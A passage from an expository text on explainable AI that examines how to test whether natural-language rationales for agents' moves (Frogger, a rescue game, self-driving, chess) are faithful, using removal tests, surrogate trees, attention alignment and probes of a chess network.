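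The two measurements are also less direct than their names suggest. GPT-4o, rather than people, rated plausibility, with human-written explanations as a reference. One of its six criteria was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o had no means of knowing. The faithfulness score compares where the answer and the explanation come from inside the network, but does not check whether the explanation's claims are true. Other tests of faithfulness gave quite different results. For the smallest model without the extra training, on the common-sense task, Yeo and colleagues' measure gave −0.06 and a rival measure gave 0.82, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

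Even a firm correlation in language models would not carry over to Frogger. A language model produces its answer and its explanation with the same network, so training can improve both. The Frogger generator and the Frogger agent are separate programs with no shared parameters, so more training data would make the generator's sentences more convincing without changing the values in the agent's table.

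## Testing a rationale against what the agent does

Ratings cannot distinguish between two agents that make the same move, but a game lets testers check a rationale more directly. Software can restore an earlier state, change one thing on the board and let the agent move again. If a rationale gives a car as the reason for stepping right, a tester can remove the car and see whether the frog still steps right.

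### Removing the reason

The test works for any game that software can replay, and it has four steps:

1. Extract the reason. The tester notes which object the rationale cites, and what the frog should do without it. "I had cars to the left and in front of me" cites two cars and implies that the frog would otherwise have gone up.
2. Check the scene. If the cited object is not on the board, the rationale is contextually inaccurate and there is nothing to remove.
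3. Remove the cited object, leave everything else alone, and run the agent from that state.
4. Restore the original state, remove an object that the rationale does not mention but that is equally near the frog, and run the agent again.

The last step is to remove uncited cars as a control. Removing any nearby car sends the table-based agent to a different row of its table, which may favour a different move. So a change of move supports the rationale only if it happens more often for cited cars than for uncited ones.

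The tester also needs many situations. The table-based agent always makes the same move in the same state, so 200 reruns of one situation would produce one result 200 times. (An agent that chooses partly at random needs reruns of the unedited state as well, to show how often its move changes for no reason.)

Suppose a tester collects 400 situations in which the generator cites a car. In 200 of them, chosen at random, she removes the cited car, and the frog's move changes in 60. In the other 200 she removes an uncited car at the same distance, and the move changes in 50. The rates are 30% and 25%, a gap of 5 points. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is

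1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 points either way. The interval runs from −4 to +14, so the test gives no evidence that the cited cars mattered more than any other car nearby. Without the control, she might have reported that the rationales were right 30% of the time.

An advantage of 10 points would also fit the data, so the result does not prove that the citations were worthless. About 600 situations in each group would shrink the margin to 5 points, and a simulator could run them quickly. Trying both removals in every situation would also shrink the margin. If the move changed under both removals in 40 of 200 situations, under only the cited removal in 20, and under only the control in 10, the gap would still be 5 points but the margin would be about 5.

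Counting every change of move as support for the rationale can overstate how faithful the generator is. A frog that stands still once the two cars are gone has changed its move, but not in the way the rationale implies.

Some rationales, such as the frog wanting to catch its breath, do not correspond to any object that could be removed, and no edit to the board would contradict them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found the same problem in researchers' explanations of game-playing agents. They studied saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. In 11 papers they found 46 claims that relied on such maps, only 3 of which came with further experimental evidence. They could not see how anyone could disprove one claim, that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

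They recommended rewriting such claims so that an experiment could refute them, and tested three by editing the game. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps showed that the displayed score was often as important to the agent as its own character. When the researchers altered the displayed score during play, the agent collected less reward, typically because it died earlier, so the score had apparently been influencing its moves. A generator trained on human players would not give that reason, and removal tests would miss it because they only check the reasons a rationale cites.

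### Testing claims automatically

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of test for agents that play Crafter, an open-world game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards, so that one sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model drafted an explanation of an agent's choice and split it into claims. For each doubtful claim, it planned up to three tests that involved running the agent on altered states.

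One example is the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. The test deletes the iron from the state and reruns the agent. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim counts as refuted, and the system deletes or rewrites it. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the claim counts as corroborated. When a test fails or gives an ambiguous result, the system must drop the claim or express it with uncertainty.

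To score the finished explanations, a language model derived five predictions from each one. Each prediction paired a change to the state with the move the agent should then make. Software, rather than the language model, applied the change, ran the agent and checked whether its move matched the prediction. A language model also graded how well the explanations read. The benchmark has 41 scenarios.

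| How the system wrote the explanation | Predictions that came true | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| With tools, but no testing of claims | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| With tools and a general self-review | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| With tools and testing of claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The untested explanations read almost perfectly but predicted very little of what the agent did. Having the model review its own draft without running the agent didn't help. Testing the claims by running the agent more than doubled the prediction score, though more than half of the predictions still failed.

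Kim and colleagues caution that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in an explanation. The predictions depend on what each explanation claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. They did not test whether people understood the agents better. Their comparison is also a little unfair to the other systems, which did not get the same number of extra agent runs to use in some other way.

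In one example, two agents face the same state and make the same move, but follow different rules. An explanation based only on knowledge of the game can be right about at most one of them. A study of simulated rescue workers measured how badly such explanations do.

### Two strategies, one move

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, introduced a method for explaining an agent's behaviour from a record of its states and moves. They developed it further in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Their main test was a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. Both can move to a neighbouring room at each step, and they know only what is in the rooms that one of them has visited.

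For the accuracy tests, the researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the right explanation for every move. They used three strategies:

- Clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they turn up (called Exploit in 2023 and Rescue in 2025).
- Explore every room first, and only then go back for rubble and victims (Explore, later Search).
- Follow a fixed route and ignore everything else (Fixed).

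The method first trains a decision tree to copy the agent's moves in a form people can read. Such a copy is called a *surrogate*. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular room contains rubble, and each sequence of answers leads to a move. The researchers trained the tree in rounds. They let both the agent and the tree play, recorded what the agent would have done in the states the tree reached, and added these examples to the training data. Otherwise one mistake could lead the tree into situations it had never learned to handle.

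To explain a move, the software follows the tree's questions for the current state and turns the answers into a list of statements, such as that room (2, 2) contains rubble and that the medic is not in room (1, 4). It gives this list to a language model with the move, a description of the game and three sample explanations. The list differs between strategies, and for the engineer that explores first, it is mostly about whether rooms have been explored.

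The researchers compared this arm with two others. One received the current state, the move and a sample of the agent's other moves, while the other received only the current state and the move. Like the Frogger generator, this last arm had no information about the agent itself, but it used a general-purpose language model instead of a network trained on players' remarks.

The most revealing test used *ambiguous states*, in which two strategies lead to the same move now but to different moves next. For instance, an engineer steps east, which fits both clearing rubble at once and exploring first. The language model, GPT-4, explained the move, and a human expert judged whether it had identified the right strategy. Each figure below is the share of correct answers in 20 samples, 10 for each role.

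| Information given to GPT-4 | Agent clears rubble at once | Agent explores first |
|---|---|---|
| State and move only | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| State, move and samples of other moves | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Surrogate's answers and the move | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without information about the agent, GPT-4 explained the move as an attempt to reach rubble or a victim. That explanation is often right for an agent that clears rubble at once, but never for one that explores first. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model relied on assumptions about how a rescue worker behaves. The samples of other moves did not correct these assumptions.

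An uninformed explainer cannot do well on both agents, because its input is the same whichever agent made the move. Suppose that, for a given state and move, it names the first strategy with probability p and the second with probability q. Then p is its accuracy on the first agent and q its accuracy on the second. It names at most one strategy at a time, so p + q cannot exceed 1, and its average accuracy cannot exceed 0.5, however capable the language model is. This limit holds only approximately for the researchers' figures, because they sampled states for each agent separately. The surrogate arm's two scores add up to 1.80, which is possible only because its input depended on the agent.

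If the researchers had tested only the agent that clears rubble at once, the uninformed arm would have seemed to do well. It scored 0.70 and the surrogate arm 0.90, but with 20 samples each, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.24, so the gap could be chance. An explainer can therefore seem to understand an agent when the agent merely does what everyone expects. Kim and colleagues found the same problem outside games. They tested whether a language model could predict how three well-known types of classifier, for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, would respond to changes. Without access to the classifiers, the model was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they retrained the classifiers without their most important feature, the model's accuracy fell to 60% or 68% (the paper's table and text give different figures).

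The fixed-route agent's behaviour was even more clearly unexpected. The surrogate arm recognised in 80% of samples that the agent was ignoring rubble and victims, compared with 5% for the arm given examples of other moves and 0% for the uninformed arm.

The prompt may have contributed to GPT-4's expectation. A human expert wrote its sample explanations without knowing the strategies. The 2025 paper includes one of the samples given to the other two arms, about an engineer that is supposed to explore first. The expert wrote that the engineer was probably heading for the closest rubble, although three rooms were still unexplored. If the paper labelled the example correctly, the expert made the same mistake as the model.

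The surrogate arm had weaknesses too. On the agent that explores first, it identified the strategy in 90% of ambiguous states but the room the agent was heading for in only 35%. The tree also copies the agents imperfectly. In the rescue game, it matched 83% to 100% of their moves, depending on role and strategy. It matched 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a simple navigation task.

The system produces an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same move. For the engineer that explores first, about one move in six gets no explanation, and these are the moves that the tree's rules don't account for. The equivalent in the Frogger example might well be the step to the right in state C. The first 2023 paper cautiously describes the tree's rules as ones with which the agent "may have reasoned". Hand-written strategies are also easier to copy with a tree than the behaviour of a large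 trained network, so the figures might be lower for the kind of agent that most needs explaining.

### Can people predict the next move?

*Next-move prediction* tests whether an explanation helps people predict what an agent will do. The Frogger studies did not include this test. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used it with 29 participants, who watched an animation of an agent in the rescue game without knowing its strategy. The participants predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and predicted again.

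The explanations came from the surrogate arm, the samples arm (which had samples of other moves), a human expert, or a *template* that put the tree's answers into sentences. Participants predicted significantly better with the surrogate arm's explanations than with the samples arm's, with the template or with no explanation. Their odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high. Someone who would otherwise be right 40% of the time would be right 73% to 92% of the time with odds that much higher.

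It is unclear how large the effect was in each comparison, because the main text and appendix disagree. The main text gives 14.15 for the samples arm, 18.14 for the template and 4.01 for no explanation. The appendix gives 14.15 for no explanation, 18.14 for the samples arm and 4.01 for the template. All three comparisons favour the surrogate arm in both versions.

Participants always predicted first without an explanation, so part of their improvement after reading one could come from having a second look. The comparisons with the samples arm and the template don't have this problem, because participants had read an explanation there too.

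Participants did about as well with the surrogate arm as with the human expert. But this comparison depended on 16 cases in which a participant was right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value (0.455) corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of those cases. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for either side.

Participants were told to predict the move from the explanation. The study is therefore a reasonable test of whether the explanations implied the right move, but a poorer test of how people would use them without that instruction, when they might ignore an explanation or trust it too much. Most of the participants were university students.

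Participants also saw pairs of explanations and rated on a 5-point scale which was more helpful, but their preferences did not match how well they had predicted. They showed no significant preference for the surrogate arm's explanations over the samples arm's (p = 0.28), although they had predicted much better with the surrogate arm's. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the surrogate arm's, although they had predicted about equally well with both. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation from the samples arm did not match the agent's strategy, but defended choosing it because it would have been valid for some other agent. The Frogger raters judged rationales in a similar way, by whether a sensible player could have had that reason.

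### Do people notice false statements?

In *Understanding Your Agent*, 40 participants gave 1,106 answers about which of two explanations was more helpful. They could see the agent's later moves, which gave them some way to check the explanations. About half of the samples arm's explanations contained a hallucination, either a false fact or faulty reasoning. Participants generally preferred the surrogate arm's explanations, and the preference was just as strong when the samples arm's explanation had no hallucination. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people may not have noticed the errors, or may have noticed them and found the explanations helpful anyway.

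The 2025 study tried to separate these by having participants mark errors. Its introductory slides gave an example in which an explanation said a medic was on its way to rescue a victim, but the medic then walked straight past. The researchers found no significant link between the actual errors and those participants marked, and concluded that people "cannot reliably detect hallucinations".

Their data support a weaker conclusion. The estimated odds of marking an error were 1.6 times as high when an error was present, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10. This rules out near-perfect detection, which would give odds ratios far above 10, but not moderately good detection. Hallucinations were also not always harmless in 2025. When the surrogate arm's explanations contained one, participants were less likely to prefer them to the template (p = 0.037), though the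 other comparisons showed no such effect.

Participants in 2023 also shared GPT-4's expectation. In a smaller study, 10 people could question the language model about its explanation for five minutes. They found the conversation unhelpful when the agent cleared rubble at once, as they had expected, but found the follow-up questions useful when it surprised them by exploring first. People with the same expectations as the explainer are badly placed to catch its mistakes, because a rationale saying that an engineer is heading for some rubble matches their own guess and gives them no reason to check it.

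### Where behavioural tests go wrong

A true reason can fail a removal test. Suppose a car is directly ahead of the frog and a second car is about to roll into the same square. The frog steps right, and the rationale cites the first car. Removing that car does not change the move, because the second car is still enough to keep the frog from going up. The rationale therefore fails the test, even though the first car alone would also have been enough.

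The tester could remove objects in combination, but ten objects have 1,024 possible combinations. The opposite test, which keeps only the cited object and checks whether the agent makes the same move, takes less computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes how researchers use both tests on highlighted words in text.

Sun notes that deleting things can also create situations the program has never met. In Frogger, removing a car might produce an arrangement of squares that never came up in training. Every entry in that arrangement's row of the table would still be at its starting value of 0, so the frog's move would depend on how the program breaks ties. The move would probably change, and the tester would mistake the effect of the untrained row for the car's influence. She could guard against this by counting only edited states that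 the agent visited often in training.

Atrey and colleagues reduced a similar problem by editing the game's own record of where objects were, instead of painting over part of the screen, so that the game drew a normal picture. They also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the tester intended. For example, the complete-view generator explained one of the frog's steps down by saying that a log would not arrive in time. To test this rationale, the tester should move the log closer and see whether the frog then goes up. Removing the log would test the wrong thing, because the rationale is about the log's lateness and the frog would have nowhere to land. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated edits to work poorly on agents with a memory.

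A rationale that passes every such test could still be wrong about the computation, since an agent that only looks up numbers can also go up exactly when the lane ahead is clear. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which is about robots that write out reasoning before they act, separates *behavioural* faithfulness, which researchers can assess from a system's outputs, from *mechanistic* faithfulness. To establish mechanistic faithfulness, they have to change a step inside the computation and see whether the action changes accordingly. Removing a car is somewhere between the two, because it shows that the car influenced the move but not how.

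Finally, different tests of the same explanation can disagree, as they did for Yeo and colleagues' language models. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which is part of Sun's thesis, examined how well two families of measures agree on the reasoning that language models write before answering. The first family works by editing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, and the second by making the model unlearn the content of a reasoning step. Training a model to do better on the first kind of measure also improved its score on the second in 40 of 48 cases, so the two are related. But Sun reports that gains on one measure of the first kind did not reliably carry over to others of that kind, and recommends treating the measures as a family instead of using one as a substitute for the rest.

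In the rescue game, one agent follows a fixed route. Given samples of the agent's other moves, GPT-4 predicted its next move correctly 65% of the time but identified its strategy only 5% of the time. The samples showed a north-south pattern, so GPT-4 could guess well without knowing why the agent moved that way. Given the surrogate's answers, GPT-4 identified the strategy 80% of the time but predicted the next move only 40% of the time, because the answers covered only the current move. The two measures therefore rank the samples and surrogate arms in opposite order.

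## Tying the rationale to the agent's computation

Behavioural tests can reject a bad rationale, but they don't help the generator write a better one, which requires information from the agent. The surrogate tree in the rescue game supplied some of this information by copying the agent's moves. Other researchers have given the generator the agent's attention, the scores it gives to moves, or the contents of its internal layers. In each case, part of the rationale comes from the agent and the rest from elsewhere, usually human writing.

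### Looking where the controller looks

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *introspective* explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from *rationalizations*, which only justify the behaviour afterwards. It argues that both can make people more willing to accept a self-driving car, but that rationalizations are less useful for understanding what caused a manoeuvre.

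Their system has a controller and a generator. The controller is a network that takes in dashcam video and the car's current motion and sets the acceleration and the change of course. It divides the picture into a grid of 240 regions and gives each region an attention weight. The generator writes a description and a reason, for example that the car is slowing down because the light is red. The researchers trained the controller first and froze it while they trained the generator, so the sentences cannot affect the driving.

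They compared three versions of the generator, all of which receive the controller's output:

- The *rationalization* version learns its own attention weights, with no link to the controller's.
- The *strongly aligned* version receives the picture only through the controller's weights.
- The *weakly aligned* version has its own weights, but training penalizes it when they differ from the controller's.

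The penalty is

penalty = λ × Σ αᶜ × (log αᶜ − log αʲ)

where αᶜ is the controller's weight for a region, αʲ is the generator's weight for the same region, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The sum runs over all regions and video frames. Suppose that the controller puts 0.8 of its weight on the car ahead, 0.1 on a road sign and 0.1 on the verge, while the generator puts 0.1 on the car, 0.8 on the sign and 0.1 on the verge. For that frame the sum is 0.8 × log 8 − 0.1 × log 8 ≈ 1.46. If the two sets of weights were identical, it would be 0.

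In one published example, the controller attended to a vehicle in front. The aligned generators produced reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalization version, which had not attended to that vehicle, produced "because it's turning to the right".

Sharing attention does not guarantee that a rationale reflects what determined the controller's output. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues write that areas outside the attended region cannot affect the output, but the controller computes its attention weights from the whole picture, so something in an ignored region can still change them. Some attended regions may also have no effect on the output. The researchers mention earlier work in which discarding such regions shrank the highlighted area by about 60%, but they left this filtering for later. Attention also identifies only a region, not the feature in it that the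 controller responded to. If the region contains a traffic light, the controller may have responded to its colour or to the junction that traffic lights usually mark, but the word "red" comes from the generator.

The generator learned from reasons written by crowdworkers, who watched videos from 77 hours of human driving and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are "post-hoc rationalizations", and that nobody can obtain a human account of the controller's reasoning. So although the strongly aligned version takes its evidence from the controller, it learned what counts as a good reason from people watching a different driver.

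The researchers scored the generators' reasons against the onlookers' with CIDEr-D, a word-overlap measure that gives more weight to distinctive phrases. They also asked three people to judge each version's reasons for 250 video segments, and counted a reason as correct if at least two accepted it.

| Version | CIDEr-D score | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 66.09 | 62.4% |
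| Weakly aligned | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Alignment explains only part of the gap in CIDEr-D. The two aligned versions in the table used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on few regions, while the rationalization version used one without that training. When all three used a controller without that training, the scores were 61.99, 62.24 and 64.19. In the human judgements, the weakly aligned version led the rationalization version by 5 clips out of 250, which could easily be chance.

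The judges rated the strongly aligned version lowest, although the controller's attention constrained it most. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where something important could appear, such as where a stop sign might be, and that this confuses the generator. If they are right, giving the generator more faithful input made its sentences less convincing.

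Higher scores against human-written sentences are evidence of plausibility, even when the system is grounded in the agent's computation. Unlike the Frogger generator's sentences, these depend on the controller's attention, so two controllers that drive identically can receive different explanations, which is a real improvement in the design. But the judges still see only the video and the sentence, and CIDEr-D only compares the sentence with what an onlooker wrote, so neither can detect whether the controller slowed down for the reason given. The researchers describe their result accurately when they write that alignment improves the explanations' "plausibility from a human perspective". To measure faithfulness, they would have had to edit the vehicle in front out of the video and check whether the controller still braked.

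The dataset also shows that knowing only the action, such as a car slowing down, is enough to produce a reason that overlaps a good deal with what a person would say. In 165 clips, two annotators described the action in identical words. Their reasons scored 200.72 against each other on CIDEr, while a reason taken from a different video with the same action description scored 136.72.

### Reasons from an engine's evaluation

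Attention weights need interpreting, but some game-playing programs are built from named components. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, evaluates positions with a formula that combines over 100 factors, such as *mobility* (how many legal moves a player has) and *king danger*. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) presents an algorithm that turns this formula into sentences. It rescales the factors to make them comparable, sorts them by weight, and puts the largest into sentence templates. If a player proposes a move that ranks in the bottom third of those available, the algorithm produces a warning instead.

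The algorithm can cite only factors in the formula, because no network learned these reasons from human players, but it can still cite the wrong factor. Suppose the engine's chosen move scores 0.9 for mobility and 0.3 for king safety, and the next-best move scores 0.9 and 0.1. The sentence would mention mobility because it is the largest factor, even though the two moves tie on mobility and king safety decided between them. The algorithm as published sorts the factors by weight and doesn't subtract the rejected move's scores. Stockfish also chooses its moves by searching many moves ahead, and a list of factors leaves out the line of play it found.

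Das and Chernova wanted to know whether such rationales make people better at chess. They recruited 68 crowdworkers who knew the rules, and analysed the 60 who completed all three days and were not obviously experts. Each day, participants played nine short endgames against Stockfish. In the middle three they received help, and in the other six they played alone so that the researchers could measure what they had learned. There were four conditions:

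- no help
- a hint highlighting the engine's best move
- the hint with a rationale from the engine's formula
- the hint with a rationale that could also use three extra factors supplied by the researchers, which were captures, checks and checkmates

The engine's formula had no variable for checkmate, so the researchers added one. They gave all three factors they added more weight than the engine's own.

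Players who received rationales from the engine's formula alone did not do significantly better than players who got no help or only the hint. Players whose rationales included the extra factors won significantly more often than both of those groups. Their moves were also better on average than those of players without help, though not significantly better than those of players with hints. The two rationale groups did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that the extra factors helped, though with about 15 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

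From the second day, players with the extra factors were significantly more likely than those with only the engine's factors to believe they had improved, though their play was not significantly better.

Das and Chernova conclude that rationales generated from a program's internal model can teach people, but their results support this only when an expert's reasons supplement the model's. A rationale about checkmate is true of the board and useful to a beginner. The checkmate may well be why the engine chose the move, since an engine's search finds checkmates. But the algorithm takes the reason from the researchers' list without checking it against the search.

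### Separating the rewards

A learning agent's evaluation has no named factors. The 55.0 in the invented Frogger table combines everything the agent expects from going up, without showing how much comes from the goal and how much from the risk of dying. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, including Riedl from the Frogger team, kept that information by training additional networks alongside the agent.

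Each additional network is an *influence predictor* for one source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. It learns from the same moves as the agent, but receives only the rewards from its own source, with minus signs removed:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ × highest U in the next state

Here r and γ mean the same as in Q-learning. The danger predictor therefore outputs high values near danger, and the goal predictor outputs high values near the goal. Neither predictor affects what the agent does.

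When a user asks why the agent did not make some other move, the software simulates both paths, averages each predictor's values along them, and puts the difference into a template. One example is "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The template adds the word "fear" to what the agent learned about the stairs in training.

In the main experiment, 81 people watched an agent cross a small grid to reach a green square. They guessed the agent's path in three rounds, without being told which coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous. The researchers arranged the dangers so that everyone's first guess was wrong, and showed each group a different explanation after each round. The group sizes below follow from the published percentages.

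| Explanation | People | Right in both later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 21 | 67% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 19 | 63% |
| None | 20 | 55% |

The influence explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but their lead over the other two could be chance. They also named the dangerous object by its colour, an advantage that has little to do with influence. Someone who has read that blue obstacles are dangerous can predict the next round from that alone. A group given only the sentence "blue is dangerous" would have shown how much the rest of the explanation added. Still, this is a test of prediction, and participants also rated these explanations highest on everything except trust.

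The researchers checked faithfulness by combining the predictors' values to choose a move and comparing it with the agent's move. The two matched 72% of the time, or 76% with a more elaborate way of combining the values. In states where at least one predictor's value exceeded 0.1, agreement rose to 83%, and at higher thresholds passed 90%. Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is very high when decisions matter most.

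That reading depends on what a high value means. According to the paper's appendix, the discount factor γ is 0.99 for the agent and 0.5 for the predictors. A reward ten moves away keeps about 90% of its value for the agent and about 0.1% for a predictor. With a reward of 1 and accurate learning, a predictor's value exceeds 0.1 only within four moves of the reward. So the states with high agreement are mostly next to the goal or a danger, where a simple rule such as "step onto the goal" would also predict the agent well. Further away, the predictors and the agent estimate different quantities.

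The method also has a weakness with odd moves, which users are most likely to ask about. In state C of the invented table, the frog steps right because of a gap in its training. Simulating the path it rejected would lead directly to states close to the goal, where the goal predictor's values are high. The software would then report that the goal has more influence on the path the frog did not take. This would not explain the move, but it would show that something was wrong.

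The researchers also trained predictors for an agent in Crafter, an open-world game, with a separate predictor for each of 15 types of achievement or setback. Over nine runs on one map, the predictors' combined values came within about 3% of the agent's own values. The match is close, but it covers only the agent's estimates of how good each situation was, not its choice of moves. The paper reports no results from users for this game.

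### Commentary that is true of the board

Language models write fluent chess commentary but often get the position wrong. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this by giving a language model information from the chess network Leela Chess Zero.

They began with concepts from Stockfish, such as king safety and passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn able to stop them). For each concept, they collected 10,000 positions in which it was strongly present and 10,000 in which it was weakest. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers in Leela's last shared layer to distinguish the two groups. To explain a move, the software scores each concept before and after the move, then gives GPT-4o the engine's evaluation and the concepts whose scores changed most.

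Five strong amateur players rated comments on 50 moves. GPT-4o alone scored 0.36 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the engine's evaluation raised this to 0.43, and adding the concepts raised it to 0.60. Comments by human players from an online forum scored 0.62. The raters also marked the errors in each comment, and could choose more than one type.

| Share of comments with this error | GPT-4o alone | With engine's evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
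|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves or pieces that don't exist | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Misjudged immediate advantage | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong verdict on the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

The extra information more than halved the crudest errors but left strategic errors about as common as before. BLEU, which measured similarity to the forum comments, had a correlation of only 0.17 with the raters' judgement of correctness and correlated negatively with fluency.

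Although the concepts come from inside Leela, the comments are not necessarily Leela's reasons. Human players, not Leela, chose the moves in the forum games. And if a classifier can find king safety in a network's numbers, the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose a move. The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy, but only 74% for one of the concepts about queens.

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (August 2026) checked chess commentary more thoroughly in *Hallucinations on the Board*. They had six language models explain 325 moves, and built a system that splits each comment into small claims and checks them with software. One of their examples is a comment that moving the queen to e4 centralizes it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an advance along the e-file. The software confirms that the queen is in the centre, but finds that it does not attack b4 and that a pawn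 on e5 blocks the file.

The table below shows the share of checkable claims that were false and the share of expert annotators' points that the comments covered. Four of the models wrote comments both with and without access to chess tools such as Stockfish.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert points covered, no tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
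| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | not tested | 16.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | not tested | 13.9% | not tested |

The smaller models mostly put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 usually described the current position correctly but lost track of it after several imagined moves. With tools, most of the remaining errors were tactical, such as overlooking a defence. The true error rates are probably higher, because the checking system missed 21% of a sample of 29 false claims that four strong players had all confidently rejected.

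Language models, like people, can mistake fluent comments for accurate ones. Hebbar and colleagues also tested Kim, Goh and colleagues' automatic grader, which uses a language model to rate commentary. Of 264 comments in which at least half the checkable claims were false, the grader rated 40% at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

These checks measure contextual accuracy much better than the 2017 Frogger test did, because the software compares each claim with the position itself. It also compares the comment's verdict on a move with the engine's. But a comment can pass every check and still be wrong about why a player made the move. Suppose an engine plays a knight move that attacks the queen and also prepares a checkmate. A comment that mentions only the queen would be accurate and might be instructive, but the engine might have played the same move if the queen had been elsewhere. Testing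 that would require moving the queen and running the engine again, or examining the engine's internal computation.

### Plans inside a chess network

The table-based Frogger agent has nowhere to store the plans that some of its rationales describe. A neural network might represent a plan, and researchers have found evidence of planning in Leela's network.

The complete Leela engine searches through possible lines of play, so anyone can read its plans in the search record. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the harder case of the network alone, which processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. The network keeps a separate representation of each of the 64 squares through its 15 layers, so researchers can examine what it stores about each square.

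One of their puzzles illustrates the method. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers kept about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, since these are the ones most likely to require looking ahead. They found three pieces of evidence:

- *Patching.* They used the same technique as Yeo and colleagues, but in the other direction, copying the numbers for a single square at a single layer from an altered position into the run on the original one. They then measured how much less likely the correct move became. Copying the numbers for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10 it was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.
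- *Cutting a link.* One attention head often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. Setting that single weight to zero reduced the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, which would take a probability of 50% to 18% or lower.
- *Reading out.* A simple probe, trained to find the player's next move in the network's numbers, was right 92% of the time. The same probe on an untrained network was right 15% of the time.

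These methods could test a rationale that claims a plan, such as "I gave up the knight so that my rook could give mate on h4". A tester would first use the probe to check whether the network represents the rook's move to h4. She would then alter the position so that the mate no longer works, copy the network's activations for h4 from that position into the original run, and measure how far the knight move's probability falls. As a control, she would do the same for other squares. If copying the h4 activations lowers the probability much more than copying the others, the planned mate contributed to the choice. If the rationale had instead described a later queen move to another square, and copying that square's activations made no difference, she would have good reason to reject it.

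A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the network could store a plan in a form that the test misses. For example, Jenner and colleagues found that the squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important, and they are not sure why. A true rationale about the pawn being forced to capture might therefore fail the test. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead and don't claim that the network uses it in every position. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, so their results could not support a rationale such as "I considered the queen sacrifice but preferred the rook".

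Cruz (2025) continued this work on the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and identified more attention heads involved in look-ahead. Other groups have reported planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) complicates any rationale about planning. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the network ranked the winning move first partway through but chose another move in the final output. The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

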